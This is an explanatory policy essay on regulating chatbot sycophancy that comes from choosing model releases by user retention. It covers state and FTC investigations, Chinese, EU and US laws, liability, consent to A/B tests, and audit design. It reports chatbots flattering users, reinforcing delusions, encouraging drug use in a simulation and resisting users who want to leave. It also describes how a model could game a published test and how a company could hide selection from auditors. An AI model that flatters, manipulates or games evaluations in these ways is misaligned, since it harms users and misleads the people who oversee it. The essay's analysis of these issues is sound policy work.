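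On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on behalf of a coalition of states. The subpoena covers user engagement and retention, among many other subjects, according to an anonymous source cited in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's list of subjects, quoted by Political Wire (2026), also includes "model sycophancy". Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* reports that the Journal had viewed the subpoena.

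The states asked for both retention figures and sycophancy scores, and if investigators receive both for the same candidate versions, they can calculate how closely the two correlate.

The states have not published the subpoena. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and had received no answer when Condon (2026) wrote *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO looms*. OpenAI confirmed the investigation and said it would engage constructively. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) counts 42 attorneys general in the coalition, a number that Reuters and AP don't give. The ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* cites a New York Times report that New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation. No findings were public by early December 2026.

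Eight states sued OpenAI in October, though they may have acted separately. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, each suing in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has built protections such as parental controls and break reminders. Florida, which sued in June, alleges a financial motive. According to ArcaMax, the state argues in its complaint that longer conversations give OpenAI more data and make purchases more likely.

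These cases rest on consumer-protection law, which generally forbids deceptive and unfair practices. Choosing versions by retention isn't deceptive in itself, but it could become so if the company tells the public something different. OpenAI says publicly that it pays attention to return visits, so a deception claim about that metric would be weak. Its commitment not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site" is riskier, because a state could compare it with the release records. One awkward result is that companies can reduce this risk by making no commitments.

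A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves" and that the benefits don't outweigh. Users can hardly avoid a change in a chatbot's manner that nobody told them about. The state would still have to prove the injury and show that benefits such as better answers don't outweigh it.

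### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to report on their companion chatbots. Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, named them in a statement as Character Technologies, Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used its section 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without a particular case in mind.

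The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* defines a companion product broadly enough to include a general assistant that can offer emotional support, advice or entertainment. Several of its demands directly concern release decisions.

| What companies must provide | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Plans and features meant to make chats longer or more frequent | Whether staff saw a warmer manner as a way to increase use |
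| Minutes of use per day, at the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles | Heavy use that an average would hide |
| For each materially changed version, the main metrics, the thresholds and the job title of whoever approved it | How the company decided to launch |
| Research on harm or engagement, including A/B tests | Results for versions that lost |
| Documents about concerns that employees raised | Warnings that the company overruled |

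OpenAI and the Times give different accounts of whether staff warned of sycophancy before the April 2025 update, and the documents about employees' concerns could settle the question. The order covers concerns about any adverse effect of a chatbot's output, and it counts chat messages, such as those on Slack, as documents.

The demand about individual versions applies to updates with "materially different or improved features, capabilities, accuracy, or reliability". That list doesn't include tone, so a company could argue that the demand doesn't cover an update that only made its chatbot warmer. The demand for research has no such limit, so it should still cover the A/B test behind the update if the test measured engagement.

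The FTC will publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so its study may show how common it is to choose versions by retention but is unlikely to show how OpenAI chose HH. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) in June that the companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish the study "sometime next year". He also wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement actions.

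The FTC has since opened a second investigation, which it confirmed on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that these cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi doesn't mention engagement metrics, so the 2025 orders remain the more relevant federal inquiry.

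### Which laws would reach a retention metric

In the earlier example, a company tests five variants and releases the one with the best next-day retention, which happens to be the most flattering. Whether a law applies to this company depends on what the law regulates.

In draft rules published in December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed that providers of human-like AI services must not make addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. This would cover a company whose plans describe dependence as the aim. A company that chooses chatbot versions by retention could argue that its goal was retention and that people return to useful products too. A regulator could answer that the company in effect adopted dependence as a goal if it kept choosing this way after learning that the winning versions make people dependent, but the regulator would need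 evidence of what the company knew.

The Chinese draft also contains rules that apply regardless of the provider's goals. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and could not obstruct users who want to leave an emotional-companionship service. The second rule would cover a chatbot that argues when someone says good night, whether a designer wrote that behaviour or the provider kept it because it did well in a release test.

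Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The word "effect" helps the ban cover manipulative behavior that was selected for without a motive. The European Commission, in its guidelines, interprets the ban as covering systems that learn to manipulate in training without anyone intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to suggest otherwise. The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot in simulation that learned to encourage drug use among the few users who rewarded it. That chatbot would probably meet the requirement, but one that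 praises mediocre poems probably would not, even if the praise raised retention.

Some US states name the techniques in their laws. Washington's 2026 law on companion chatbots, which takes effect in January 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as prompting a child to return for companionship or "excessive praise" designed to foster attachment or prolong use. This law comes closest to covering the example, but only for children, and a court would have to decide whether a company that picks a flattering variant has "designed" the flattery. The argument that it has would be stronger if the company had measured sycophancy in all five variants before choosing.

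California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. For users known to be minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours "to take a break". New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar protocol and regular notices to all users that they are "not communicating with a human". A company could follow both laws and still release the chatbot variant that flatters users most. The reminders also wouldn't affect most use. Someone who talks to a chatbot for half an hour every evening for a year would never reach the three-hour mark.

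An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Legislators removed that wording before the bill passed. It would have covered much of the behavior that retention metrics select for, but it may have been too broad, since a chatbot that offers a useful follow-up also encourages use.

Courts can make a company pay for a defective design after it causes harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against Character.AI to proceed in a case over the death of a 14-year-old boy. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. MLex counted at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies by June 2026.

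In many states, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that a safer and practical alternative existed. Release tests make this unusually easy, because the company has already built the alternatives and tried them on real users. If a rejected variant was less flattering and nearly as good at everything else, the company would have to explain why it didn't release it.

Causation is a much greater obstacle. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a variant raises the number of users with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week from 560,000 to 672,000. The chance that the variant made the difference for any one of the 672,000 is only 112,000/672,000, or about 17%. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, so a plaintiff relying on statistics alone would have to show that the variant more than doubled the risk. Chat logs may provide stronger evidence in a particular case. Still,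 a variant could harm a very large number of people without any of them being able to prove it, which is a good reason not to rely only on private lawsuits.

### Whether users should consent

None of these rules requires a company to tell people that they are in a personality experiment. The best-known dispute over disclosure concerns a 2014 Facebook study by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in the news feeds of 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

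The experiment's effect was tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as consent. The journal that published the study later issued an expression of concern that users might not have been properly able to consent or opt out. It also acknowledged that the US rules on human research did not bind Facebook, a private company. Those rules generally don't cover a chatbot company's product tests either.

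The legal scholar Michelle Meyer defended such experiments in 2015. She argued that if Facebook had changed everyone's feed without testing anything, few people would have called it unethical research, and she named this inconsistency the *A/B illusion*. Meyer, Heck and colleagues later found in a series of surveys that people often objected to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they did not object to imposing either one on everybody.

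This is a strong argument for examining untested changes at least as closely as tested ones. OpenAI tried HH on a small share of its users and then released it to everyone. If the test required consent, it's hard to see why the launch didn't. A company that stopped testing to avoid criticism would still be experimenting on its users, but would learn less.

However, the argument assumes that both options are acceptable. If staff already suspect that a variant encourages delusions, the company shouldn't give it to anyone without safeguards, in a test or otherwise. The argument is also stronger for a test that measures whether people are well served than for one that measures only whether they come back, because users gain little from what the company learns from the second kind.

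Asking for specific consent to every test would also distort the results. Suppose 30% of users agree, and a new variant raises retention by 4% among them but would raise it by only 1% among everyone else. The test would show a 4% lift, but the lift across all users would be 1.9% (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) if both groups start with the same retention. A general notice with an easy opt-out would distort ordinary tests less. Companies could reserve specific consent for experiments on emotional wellbeing, as Phang and colleagues recommend, and for variants that their own testers have questioned.

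Users also have an interest in learning afterwards that a version was faulty. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, asks how OpenAI told users that they had received replies of a kind the company itself linked to mental-health risks. OpenAI explained the problem on its blog, but people who took the chatbot's advice in late April 2025 may never have read it. A message inside the affected conversations would have reached more of them.

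### Disclosure, audits and access for researchers

The same brief asks which metrics OpenAI used for the April update, what threshold the update had to meet and who authorised its release. A company could answer such questions routinely if it kept a written record of each release decision and published a short summary.

Even some opponents of heavier regulation support transparency. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology-policy think tank, criticises blanket bans and age verification but supports transparency and targeted safeguards. Ambrose is writing about child safety, not release metrics, so this is support for transparency in general.

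Companies can reasonably object that their test results are trade secrets. A competitor could learn from a detailed list of failed variants which training methods to avoid. But an auditor would need much less information to check whether the tests favour sycophancy. Suppose that for each of 16 releases, the auditor learns only whether the winner was more sycophantic than a losing variant picked at random. If the metric didn't favour sycophancy, each answer would be like a coin toss, and the winner would be more sycophantic in 12 or more of the 16 releases only about 4% of the time. The auditor could publish that count without revealing how the company trained its models.

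A check this simple would catch strong selection for sycophancy but usually miss a weaker tendency. If winners were more sycophantic 60% of the time, the auditor would have only about a 17% chance of seeing 12 or more such cases. To detect the weaker tendency reliably, the auditor would need many more releases or the actual scores.

Privacy is a more serious objection to sharing conversations, which may include people's medical problems and marital arguments. An auditor could answer many questions without them. If companies kept the losing variants, the auditor could send every variant the same invented messages and compare the replies. This would miss problems that arise only in long or unusual conversations, so researchers would sometimes need real ones. They could study these on the company's computers without taking copies away, or ask volunteers to donate their chats.

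A company might also train its model to do well on a published test without improving its behaviour elsewhere. xAI's results suggest how this could happen, since training that reduced one form of sycophancy left a related one almost unchanged. To reduce this risk, an auditor can publish how it defines the measure but keep the test messages secret, replacing some each year and keeping enough of the old ones to compare results across years.

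A company could hide the selection itself, which would be harder to detect. It could run an informal trial first, discard the plain-spoken variants and submit only flattering ones to the official test. The audit would then find little difference between the winning and losing variants. To prevent this, the record would have to come from the software that assigns users to variants, so that it includes every version that any member of the public received, however briefly.

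Outside researchers can already measure a released chatbot's conversational style, but without access to the variants that were rejected, they can't tell whether selection produced that style. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model. It lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. If a request would expose trade secrets, the company can propose another way to provide the data. The Act covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine.

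Elsewhere, researchers' access depends mostly on companies' cooperation. *AI Companions* (2026), a Stanford report, grew out of a workshop that the university organised with Anthropic. People from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI attended, and Jeffrey Hancock, a co-author of the Facebook study, was one of the organisers. Such meetings let researchers question the people who run these products, but a company that shares data voluntarily can choose which tests to leave out.
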